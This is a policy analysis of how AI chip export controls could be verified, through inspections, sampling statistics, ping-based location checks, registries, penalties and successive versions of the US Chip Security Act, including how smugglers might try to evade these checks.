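Inspectors can go to the chips, have the chips sent to them, or watch by video. IAPS rates site visits and returned chips as high in effectiveness and video as medium. Its researchers based these ratings on their judgement of how hard each method is to evade, not on tests.

Visits to the data centre allow the most thorough checks, because an inspector can count the servers, open any of them and connect a reader. They also take the most staff time, so IAPS would reserve them for high-risk exports. Some owners will resist visits, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* warns that governments may see on-site inspections as a threat to privacy and sovereignty.

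Shavit suggested that owners who do not want inspectors in their data centres could send chips to a neutral site. They could first remove storage drives containing sensitive data. CNAS and IAPS propose a version in which the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a chip by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. This would leave little time to bring the chip back from China, and the courier's receipt would show where the parcel came from.

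Removing chips for inspection should not disrupt a data centre much. CNAS proposed inspecting one in every 2,000 chips each year. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about nine in every 2,000 each year because of faults.

But returned chips have a weakness that visits do not, because the owner learns which chip the inspectors want before sending it. If chip 4711 is missing, the owner can put its label on another H100 from the same data centre and send that instead, so inspectors receive a real H100 from the right country. If 5% of the chips are missing and inspectors ask for 59, the owner needs to relabel only about three. IAPS recognises the danger and wants staff to learn to spot swapped serial numbers, but the high rating it gives this method seems justified only if staff read an identifier inside the chip.

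In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the inspector gives directions. The inspector can ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Fixed cameras are an alternative, and IAPS recommends placing each one in view of another that would record anyone tampering with it. Fixed cameras can also record someone removing a server between inspections, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using them to confirm that declared chips stay in place. With either kind of video, inspectors have to trust the owner's staff to connect a reader because they can't do it themselves.

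### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of the registered chips is missing and the owner has replaced each one with a substitute. Let q be the chance that a substitute passes inspection. An inspector who draws one registered chip at random exposes the fraud only if that chip is missing and its substitute fails, which happens with probability f(1 − q).

The chance that a single draw reveals nothing is therefore 1 − f(1 − q). For n independent draws, the inspector multiplies this number by itself n times. If inspectors want at least a chance p of exposing one substitute, they need:

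(1 − f(1 − q))^n ≤ 1 − p

To find n, take the natural logarithm of both sides and divide by ln(1 − f(1 − q)). This logarithm is negative, so the inequality changes direction:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f(1 − q))

CNAS and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) used this formula without q, which amounts to assuming that inspectors recognise every substitute.

The table shows how many chips inspectors need to check for a 95% chance of detection when 5% of the chips are missing.

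| Chance that a substitute passes (q) | Chance that one draw exposes a substitute | Chips to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 119 |
| 80% | 1% | 299 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 99% | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 100% | 0% | No number is enough |

A clean result does not prove that every chip is present. If 1% of the chips were missing, an inspector who checked 59 and recognised every substitute would have only a 45% chance of finding one. How f is chosen therefore depends on how large a loss matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough because training an advanced model takes so many chips. That argument is more convincing for a treaty on AI training than for an export rule that forbids the diversion of even one chip.

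The formula does not depend on the size of the stock, so if 5% of the chips are missing, 59 draws work as well for a million chips as for 10,000. The formula assumes a large stock and independent draws, as if the inspector could draw the same chip twice. For a small stock, it overstates the number of draws needed. If five chips out of 100 were missing, 45 draws without repeats would be enough, rather than 59.

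Clustering is a bigger problem, because H100s usually come in servers of eight and a smuggler is likely to take whole servers. An inspector in a hurry might check every chip in each server, so a sample of 59 chips would come from only eight servers. If 5% of the servers were missing, the inspector would have about a 34% chance of finding a missing one, instead of 95%. Inspectors should draw each chip from a different server if they can.

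CNAS calculated that 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 chips were missing from a stock of one million exported chips. Detecting such a loss within any six-month period would take about 460 inspections a year. If 80% of substitutes for the missing chips passed inspection, the number needed would rise from 229 to about 1,150.

Real losses at a single company may be much easier to find. Nvidia at first could not locate about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. If those chips had been missing, seven random draws from a complete list would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Forty draws would have given the same chance of detecting a missing chip even if 80% of substitutes passed inspection.

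### More chips or a closer look

Inspectors can make up for a weak identifier by checking more chips, but the number they must check rises steeply as the fakes improve. They can also spend longer on each chip to reduce q. CNAS thought staff could examine a returned chip in under ten minutes with a high-resolution camera and a plug-in scanner.

Suppose reading a label takes two minutes and 90% of substitutes pass this check. Inspectors would have to check 598 chips, which would take about 20 hours. If a ten-minute check of the device key exposed every substitute, they would have to check only 59 chips, which would take about 10 hours. The closer check exposes ten times as many substitutes, so it saves time if it takes less than ten times as long per chip. These figures are only illustrative, because the inspection proposals include no estimate of how often a fake would pass.

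IAPS suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a running chip as confirmation. If inspectors run the second check only on chips that look suspicious, a well-made fake will never reach it, so they should also check a random selection of the chips that passed the first screen.

Checking more chips does not always help. In the formula, each substitute has an independent chance of being detected. That is reasonable for stickers moved by hand, since some will be crooked or torn, but a program that reports false serial numbers may fool an inspector every time or not at all. If there is an 80% chance that the inspector can't detect the program, the chance of exposing the fraud never rises above 20%, even after 30,000 checks. Inspectors would do better to vary their methods, for example by reading the fused ID of some chips and testing whether others perform like an H100.

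Even imperfect checks can deter smugglers, because they have to prepare without knowing which chips inspectors will draw. Someone who takes 500 H100s from a data centre of 10,000 needs 500 substitutes in place for a surprise visit. If inspectors only read labels, dead circuit boards are enough. If they also switch the chips on, the smuggler needs 500 working processors that report false identifiers. If they also test whether the chips are the right model, the substitutes may have to be H100s, and buying them would leave little profit from selling the originals.

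This should discourage profit-seeking brokers, but it would not stop a government that wanted particular chips for a secret project and did not care what the substitutes cost.

### Surprise and simultaneous visits

An owner who knows the date of an inspection needs the chips, or convincing fakes, for only that day. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly set out their dummies before both inspections they faced. An owner could also borrow chips from another company and return them afterwards.

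Inspectors can prevent much of this by choosing dates at random and giving little notice. Even if they come twice a year on average, they might return the day after a visit, so the owner can never rule out an inspection. Baker reports that nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to give 24 hours' notice of certain inspections, but that countries which accept the agency's stricter rules agree to two hours or less. Surprise does not help against dummies that stay in the racks all year, so inspectors would still have to look closely at the chips.

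A surprise visit to one site can also warn the owner to prepare its other sites. Suppose a company has declared 1,000 chips in Johor and 1,000 in Kuala Lumpur, but has secretly sold half of the 2,000. Inspectors visit Johor on Monday and find 1,000 chips. That night the company drives the chips to Kuala Lumpur and changes the labels. On Tuesday the inspectors find 1,000 chips there, so both sites pass.

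If two teams arrive at the same time, the company has only 1,000 chips to fill 2,000 places. The teams have to cover every site that the chips could reach before the inspectors do, including sites of other companies that might be helping. They also have to monitor the exits. Baker describes checking everything that leaves the data centre, or a room not yet inspected, as a possible way to stop owners from moving undeclared chips out of sight. This would also stop an owner from showing a chip twice.

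Simultaneous visits take more staff, which is another drawback of weak identifiers. If the chips have device keys, one team can visit the sites in turn, because a chip from Johor can't produce the signature of one from Kuala Lumpur. Without such keys, a small team could put tamper-evident seals on the chips it has seen and look for those seals at the next site.

An owner might also claim to have shipped the missing chip the day before. Baker describes another option, which would require data centres to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that inspectors always have enough to check. A register that requires notice before a chip leaves would make the excuse harder to use, since an unreported shipment would itself break the rules.

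### How many inspectors it would take

In 2023 Shavit estimated how large a worldwide inspection system for AI training would need to be for a 90% chance of detecting any forbidden training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is more than five times as many chips as existed in 2022.

Shavit estimated that the system would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year. He assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central place. That would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

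So many inspections are needed because the run would occupy only about 1,300 of the 10 million chips (0.013%) for a month. Larger runs take far fewer inspections to catch. For 10 million ordinary H100s, Shavit calculated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations would require 77,200 inspections a year, but catching one 13 times as large would require only about 6,000.

Unlike BIS's inspectors, these inspectors would have looked inside each chip for records of its past calculations. Manufacturers would first have had to make chips save such a record about once every ten days. The estimate also leaves out substitutes. If 80% of them passed, the same system would need nearly 1.2 million inspections a year and about 1,160 inspectors.

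BIS has far less capacity than this. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, counted six BIS export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. They also cite reports that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate inside China.

Grunewald proposes that private auditors carry out the inspections, with BIS accrediting them and approving their plans. IAPS noted in 2026 that no such accreditation system existed. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month per million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that auditors visit large sites more often. That is only 420 visits in six months, but on each visit the auditor would count all the servers at the site and examine a few closely. The count would reveal empty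 racks, but the chance of detection would probably be lower than 95% if the owner filled the gaps with dummy servers.

### When every substitute passes

If every substitute passes, q is 100% and no draw can expose one. Inspectors could then check every chip on the register and find nothing wrong. To detect substitutes, they would need evidence that does not depend on the identifier.

The people involved are one source of evidence, since moving hundreds of servers takes drivers, warehouse workers and technicians, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, partly because they need little new technology. How well whistleblower programmes and interviews work depends on how many people know about the fraud and how loyal or convincing they are.

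Another approach is to watch the chips constantly, so that inspectors see any removal and do not have to recognise a replacement later. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would combine on-site inspectors with tamper-proof cameras. The paper cites as a precedent American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. Constant monitoring would be practical for a few hundred large data centres but much harder for thousands of small owners.

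Inspections of registered sites also can't find chips at places nobody has declared. IAPS points out that nuclear inspectors concentrated on declared facilities in the 1980s and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. Baker found that in three of the four countries where the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities, it did so mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Tips could help find chips in the same way. If an informant in Shenzhen read chip 4711's fused ID, BIS could trace it to the owner in Johor, even if the substitute there had just passed an inspection.

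## Checking where a chip is from a distance

Inspectors can visit only a few sites, and a smuggler may have months to move chips between visits. If a chip can sign messages, a registry can also check it every day over the internet. The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server times a chip's signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server.

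GPS would be more precise but much easier to fake. IAPS puts its accuracy at about 3 metres in good conditions, although a chip inside a data centre may not receive the satellite signals at all. Researchers built a device for about $200 that imitates those signals, and a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Locating a chip by its internet address isn't much safer, because the owner can route its traffic through another country.

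### Turning a delay into a distance

Suppose the register lists chip 4711 in Johor, and the registry has a trusted server across the strait in Singapore. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a new random challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its device key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature with the public key in the register.
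4. The server calculates how far away the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and back, so only half of the time counts towards the distance. For a round trip of T milliseconds, the maximum distance D in kilometres is:

D = 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T

A round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, even if a busy network or a slow signature caused the delay.

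Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre. At the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, a 10 ms reply could have come from 1,500 km away. Smugglers cannot beat a limit based on this speed, but honest owners will find it harder to meet. To show that a chip is within 1,000 km, they would need a reply within 6.7 ms instead of 10 ms. After experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that chips close enough to pass might fail this stricter test more than half the time.

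An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there reaches Singapore at least 26 ms after the request through fibre, or 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. If chip 4711 replies in 3 ms, it is within 450 km of Singapore even at the vacuum speed, so it cannot be in Shenzhen. A reply that takes 30 ms could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested network.

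### How precise the check has to be

Export officials mainly need to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, which is easier than finding the building it is in. In 2024, IAPS thought that chip makers should probably add the country-level check as soon as possible, but that more general location checks still needed research.

How hard it is to rule out a place depends on its distance from the nearest trusted server. The table uses two border examples from IAPS and adds Singapore.

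| Trusted server | Place to rule out | Distance | Reply must take less than (fibre) | Reply must take less than (vacuum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | about 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | about 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

Chips in Johor have plenty of time to reply to the server in Singapore. In Gdansk, the network and the chip's signature together would have to take less than a millisecond, so many chips that are where their owners say they are would probably fail the check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests timing signals over satellite links for chips near such borders. The chips' owners would probably have to install antennas, and the registry's operator would have to pay for access to the satellites.

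Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The direct distance is about 7,500 km, but the message travels 11,050 km. Even with no other delay, the server could only establish that the chip is within 11,050 km.

The registry knows how far apart its servers are, so it can estimate these detours by having the servers ping each other. It could then subtract the usual extra delay, but a smuggler might exploit this. For example, if traffic between a data centre and the server normally takes 12 ms, the registry might subtract 10 ms for detours. An owner who rents dark fibre, which is spare cable that avoids the usual routes and congestion, might avoid that delay and use the 10 ms allowance to hide a move of up to 1,000 km. Installing more servers near data centres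 would be safer than making large allowances for slow routes.

With several servers, the registry can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap. IAPS expects methods of this kind to be accurate to between 10 and 1,000 km. It cites a 2023 algorithm whose median error was under 10 km where there were many well-placed servers.

But researchers developed most of these methods to catch cloud companies that moved customers' data abroad to save money. A smuggler has more reason than those companies to manipulate the result. Some algorithms estimate the most likely position from all the delays, so an owner might shift the estimate by slowing the replies to certain servers. The circles are harder to manipulate, because extra delay can only make them larger.

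### Which device replied

Timing shows only how close the replying device is. If the registry asks for a serial number, the owner can ship chip 4711 to Shenzhen and program a cheap computer in Johor to report that number. The computer will reply in 3 ms, and the registry will locate the computer instead of the chip. Adding more servers would make the computer's location more precise but wouldn't reveal the chip's.

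A device key inside the processor prevents the cheap computer from answering for the chip, unless someone has extracted the key. Without it, the computer has to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply, which adds at least 17 ms. That delay reveals the forwarding, which an ordinary identity check would miss.

Many H100s and newer Nvidia chips could use their existing attestation for location checks, though AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that they would need a firmware update. The A100 has no such attestation, so a ping can't reliably show which A100 replied, or whether an A100 replied at all.

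### Why slow fingerprints make poor clocks

Tee and Happel proposed using their hardware fingerprints in place of the key, but their program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. The fibre formula converts a 2.9-second delay to a distance of 290,000 km, more than seven times the Earth's circumference. The registry would therefore have to subtract the program's expected running time before calculating the distance.

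This requires a very accurate estimate of the running time. Suppose it varies by 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration:

2.9 seconds × 1% = 29 ms
29 ms × 100 km per ms = 2,900 km

An error of 2,900 km is larger than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A chip in Shenzhen that finished 1% faster than the registry expected would save more time than the signal needs for the round trip through fibre. An owner might achieve this by running the chip slightly faster.

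To keep the error below 300 km, the registry would have to predict the running time to within 3 ms, or about 0.1%. With a shorter program that took a tenth of a second, a 1% variation would add only 100 km of error, but the fingerprint might be less distinctive.

Combining a fingerprint with a device key would not solve the problem. A smuggler who had extracted the key could sign the timed challenge on a computer in Johor and forward the fingerprint request to the real chip in Shenzhen. The registry would notice only if it could detect a delay of about 26 ms in a reply that takes nearly three seconds. Until someone makes fingerprinting much faster or its timing more predictable, it is better suited to confirming a chip's identity during an inspection.

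### How pings compare with other methods

In October 2026, CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five kinds of location check. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

| Method | Met all four criteria? |
|---|---|
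| Physical inspections | Yes |
| Chips sent in by mail | No |
| Video inspections | No |
| Inventory management tools | No |
| Geolocation | Pings did, but GPS and network-based methods did not |

Every method that failed was too weak on security, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough. IAPS rated mailed chips more favorably than CSET did, but CSET's judgment seems better where inspectors rely on labels.

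CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating in each one how much pings and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This result does not depend on a single guess about costs or smuggling, but the model could still be wrong about how smugglers would respond. If they found a cheap way to extract keys from every H100, pings would detect few of their chips, regardless of how much was spent.

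A registry can use the same servers to check every chip, so the cost per chip could be low. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS estimated that a system would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $2.50 to $12.50 per chip for a stock of one million chips. Daily checks would cost little more than monthly ones.

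Inspections are much more expensive, by a rough calculation. If an inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit assumed, and cost $200,000 including travel, each check would cost $200. The money needed for the servers, at the highest estimate, would pay for only 62,500 checks, or one for every 16 chips in the stock.

A method's value depends on more than how many diverted chips it finds per dollar. Random inspections may be enough to estimate the share of chips that are missing, but pings are more useful for identifying which ones, because the registry can try to contact every chip.

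The server estimate is much higher than one from 2024, when IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. By the later figures, even the smallest network would cost $2.5 million in its first year. This is still very little compared with the value of the chips, since it would buy only about 83 H100s at $30,000 each.

Estimates of how soon a system could be ready also differ. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated ping-based tracking as highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years. In 2026, IAPS included it among methods that could be ready in about a year. The estimates may differ partly because tracking for a treaty has to withstand governments, which can spend far more than smugglers on defeating it. Transformer describes a demonstration on an H100, which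 supports the shorter estimate for export controls. The chip industry's trade association still questions whether such tracking is feasible.

Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. CSET's *export controls* page concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by a small number of physical inspections. Some of those inspections should be at sites where every chip replies normally, because pings would not reveal a smuggler who had copied the keys.

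### Chips that cannot reply

A chip can't respond to pings while it is boxed and switched off. IAPS considers shipping and warehousing a significant gap in ping-based checks, and smugglers have often diverted chips at this stage. Pings could not have located the servers in the Super Micro case on their alleged journey to China, because nobody had switched them on.

The registry could partly close this gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply. A buyer that expected to install 2,000 chips by March would have to explain any that had not replied by then. If construction was late, an inspector could visit the warehouse or ask for a video walkthrough. A smuggler would still have until March to move the chips, but officials would know which ones to look for.

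A chip smuggled to Shenzhen will probably not reply to the registry. Its new owner can block its messages to and from the registry and keep using it, unless the chip needs the registry's permission to run. The most common sign of smuggling would therefore be a chip that has stopped replying, rather than a signed message from China.

Some honest owners also keep their chips off the internet. Military and other sensitive data centres may be air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. Even ordinary data centres have firewalls that block unexpected messages, so their owners would have to let the registry's challenges through.

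Newsroom America reports that the Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept inspections or company statements as alternatives to ping-based signals. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that periodic on-site audits would protect air-gapped sites. A company's statement is much weaker evidence than an inspection because it depends on the company's honesty.

Inspectors could also use pings in an isolated data centre without connecting it to the internet. They could bring a server they trust, connect it to the internal network and send a challenge to every chip. Any chip that replied within 1 ms would have to be less than 150 km away, because signals can't travel faster than light. Inspectors could check thousands of device keys this way in one visit. The owner would still have to trust the inspectors' server or be allowed to examine it first.

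Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes having neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together, which could reveal removals between visits. If someone removed one server from a rack, the others would lose contact with it. A smuggler could avoid detection by moving the whole rack and keeping its servers connected, so at least one server would need to be in contact with something that could not move.

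### What the register adds

A distance measurement is not very useful unless officials know where the chip should be. A reply from within 450 km of Singapore is normal for a chip registered in Johor but suspicious for one registered in Germany. If the registry lists each chip's expected location, officials can also choose a nearby server in advance and decide how quickly the chip should reply.

The register also lists the chips that never reply. If 950,000 of one million registered chips reply with valid signatures, officials can look up the owners of the other 50,000.

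The table shows how a registry could interpret the possible results for a chip with a device key.

| Result | What it means | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick reply, valid signature | The chip is near the server, unless someone has copied its key | Not needed |
| Slow reply, valid signature | The chip works, but its location is uncertain | A detour or a congested network |
| Reply with an invalid signature | The reply does not prove which device sent it | A software fault or an error in the register |
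| No reply | The chip's location is unknown | A power failure, a repair or a firewall |

A chip's earlier results can help officials interpret a new result. IAPS suggests recording how long a chip normally takes to reply and looking for sudden changes. If all 10,000 chips in a data centre go from 3 ms to 30 ms on the same day, the network has probably changed, but if only 400 do, someone may have moved them.

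A failure to reply is also more suspicious when many chips from one owner stop replying together. Among 10,000 chips in use, a few will always be broken or under repair. But if 500 new chips stop replying in the same week and none replies again within a month, repairs are an unlikely explanation. Officials could then ask the owner to show them some of the 500.

Mobile phone networks already combine remote checks with a central list. Each phone sends a unique identification number when it connects, and the network can refuse a phone whose owner has reported it stolen. Smuggled AI chips are harder to catch because they can work without connecting to any network the registry controls, and the people who have them will not report them missing. The registry therefore has to detect missing chips by keeping its own list and regularly trying to reach each chip on it.

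Companies may worry that regular pings would reveal too much about their business. The pings show roughly how far a chip is from the server and whether it is connected, but they don't need to include what the chip is computing. IAPS describes the system as a way for owners to prove their claims about location, not a way for regulators to monitor them without their cooperation. But a competitor could use a record of when thousands of chips were switched on to see how fast a company was expanding, so the registry would have to protect the results as carefully as its list of owners.

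## Acting on a discrepancy: legal duties, investigation and penalties

Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 H100s registered to a cloud company in Johor stop responding to the registry in the same week. Its staff can't tell whether the company has sold the chips or moved them, or whether a network switch has failed. To find out, they need someone who is legally required to answer their questions, and at present there may be no such person in Johor.

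### From the alert to a penalty

Investigators should start with innocent explanations, which are easy to check. IAPS cites a failure rate of about nine chips in 2,000 a year. At that rate, a site of this size would replace about 45 chips a year, so ordinary breakdowns can't explain the loss of 400, but a power cut could. The company could send a power log or repair records, or switch the chips back on.

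If nothing explains the discrepancy, the last holder named in the register has to produce the chips or say who has them. American law imposes only part of this duty. BIS requires exporters to keep records for five years and can subpoena companies in the United States. It can also make inspections a condition of an export licence, but a company that bought its chips from a reseller may never have accepted such a condition.

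The next step is to inspect the site, which usually requires the host government's cooperation. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, a government that blocks a check has 60 days to allow it. After that, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can start moving the company to the Entity List, and sellers then need a licence that BIS will often refuse. The two periods total about four months, which is plenty of time to replace 400 chips with dummies.

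Officials should therefore suspend new deliveries to a company while its chips are missing. If only one seller stops, the company can buy elsewhere, as Megaspeed reportedly did after Nvidia cut it off. BIS can issue a temporary denial order, which lasts up to 180 days and forbids other sellers to supply the goods too. Losing supplies can hurt a company more than a fine. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) mentions $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, far more than BIS has ever collected in a single penalty. A suspension would also hurt an honest company, so officials should lift it as soon as the chips reappear.

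Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil fine for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can fine a company even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. A criminal conviction requires proof that the violation was wilful, and can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

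A seller's knowledge can therefore determine how serious the case is. Nvidia's defence is that it did not know about the smuggling (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company. A registry would create similar evidence. Once the registrar had told Nvidia about the 400 missing chips, Nvidia could not plausibly deny knowing of a problem with that customer.

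### Whether a fine deters smugglers

At $30,000 each, the 400 chips are worth $12 million, so the maximum civil fine for selling them in one illegal transaction would be about $24 million. Suppose the smuggler would make a profit of $6 million if nobody noticed, and let p be the chance of having to pay the full fine and losing the profit. The smuggler's average gain is:

(1 − p) × $6 million − p × $24 million

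This falls to zero when p is 20%. If the chance is lower, a smuggler who cares only about money still gains on average.

Even violators who are caught may not pay their fines. A front company may have no assets left by the time BIS fines it, and its owners can start another. Prison sentences are a stronger threat, but only to people whom the United States can arrest. For everyone else, officials must rely mainly on cutting off supplies and prosecuting American suppliers who knowingly helped.

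### What a weak identifier is worth as evidence

Suppose an informant in Shenzhen photographs an H100 with chip 4711's serial number on its label. Investigators trace the number to the company in Johor, but the company can reply that someone copied the number.

The value of the photograph as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be to exist if the company were guilty than if it were innocent. Suppose officials had thought there was a 5% chance (odds of 1 to 19) that the company had diverted chips. If such a photograph is ten times as likely to turn up when a company is guilty, the odds rise to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. That is a good reason to inspect the company, but much too weak a basis for punishing it.

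A second piece of evidence can make up for a weak identifier. If a shipping record were also ten times as likely under guilt as under innocence, the odds of guilt would rise to 100 to 19, a probability of 84%. That could be enough for a civil case, where BIS must show that a violation is more likely than not, but a criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, so a shipping record from the same informant would add much less.

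A valid signature from the chip's device key is far harder to fake. If it were a thousand times as likely when the suspect is guilty as when they are innocent, it would raise the original 5% probability of guilt to 98% without any other evidence. But a signature only identifies the chip, so prosecutors would still need contracts, messages or witnesses to show who sent it to China and what they knew.

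Weak identifiers are more useful for proving that someone lied. If a company declares that chip 4711 is in Johor and inspectors find that number on a dummy, prosecutors can show the declaration was false without finding the real chip. Making a false statement to BIS can itself violate export rules. The stickers in the Super Micro case could be strong evidence of a false declaration, because cameras allegedly recorded people moving them.

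A chip that does not reply gives investigators only a lead, because even a perfect device key provides no evidence unless the chip responds.

### BIS's capacity and its other sources

BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025, so it would struggle to follow up on many leads. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, more than twice the $191 million Congress provided in fiscal 2024. At $200,000 per inspector, $10 million of this would pay for 50 more inspectors. But Congress may approve less, and BIS also has to enforce controls on many goods other than AI chips.

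Money may not be the only constraint on enforcement. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Warren asking how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that". More inspectors would help little if officials were unwilling to act against a large American company.

American officials also hide tracking devices in suspect shipments. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had put trackers in shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips, sometimes inside the packaging or the servers themselves. Unlike pings, these trackers can follow a server while it is switched off. But a tracker on a box is useless once a smuggler repacks the server, as the logistics firm in the Super Micro case allegedly did. Officials also need to suspect a shipment before it leaves, so trackers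 are better for building a case than for finding the first sign of smuggling.

The accredited private auditors that Grunewald proposes could provide more staff, but auditors who depend on a company for work may avoid looking too closely. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing each company's auditor, repeating a random sample of the audits and withdrawing accreditation from audit firms that miss obvious fakes.

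Whistleblowers can reveal fraud even when a fake is good enough to fool an auditor. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations to BIS. As introduced in 2025, the bill offered them 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. For a $24 million fine, the reward would be $2.4 million to $7.2 million, a strong incentive for a warehouse worker who had seen servers leave. The incentive is weaker if the employer is a front company that will never pay its fine.

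### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to use some method of detecting diversion. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

The table compares the original text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), with the committee's version and the version Huizenga offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The committee's deadlines come from Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), and the June deadlines come from Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). All the deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law, unless the table gives another starting point.

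| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, if Commerce chooses to require it |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years, then annually for 3 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it considers appropriate | Within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |
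| Commerce keeps a record of chips' locations and users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The June amendment would also require Commerce to start an initial assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that under the committee's version stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. These are deadlines, so Commerce could act sooner.

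Whether a company would have to report the silent chips in Johor depends on the version of the text. The May 2025 text required a report only if a company received "credible information" of diversion or tampering, and a company could argue that silence alone did not qualify. The March version required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. This would cover 400 chips that stayed silent. The June amendment kept that wording, but under it the final rule "may include" the duty and no longer has to.

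### Permitted mechanisms

The May 2025 text required mechanisms "that implement location verification". A draft from July 2025 already offered more choice, and the June 2026 amendment lists four options:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
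- ping-based location verification, using software or firmware;
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted.

Commerce would decide which of these to accept and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept statements from a large American cloud company but require pings and inspections from a new company in Malaysia. An American company that relied on statements would have to show that it kept secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation, leaving out repair and disposal, when a company could easily lose track of chips.

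Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. Commerce could require unannounced visits in its regulations, since the amendment does not forbid them. The amendment also does not specify who carries out the audits, so accredited private auditors could conduct them.

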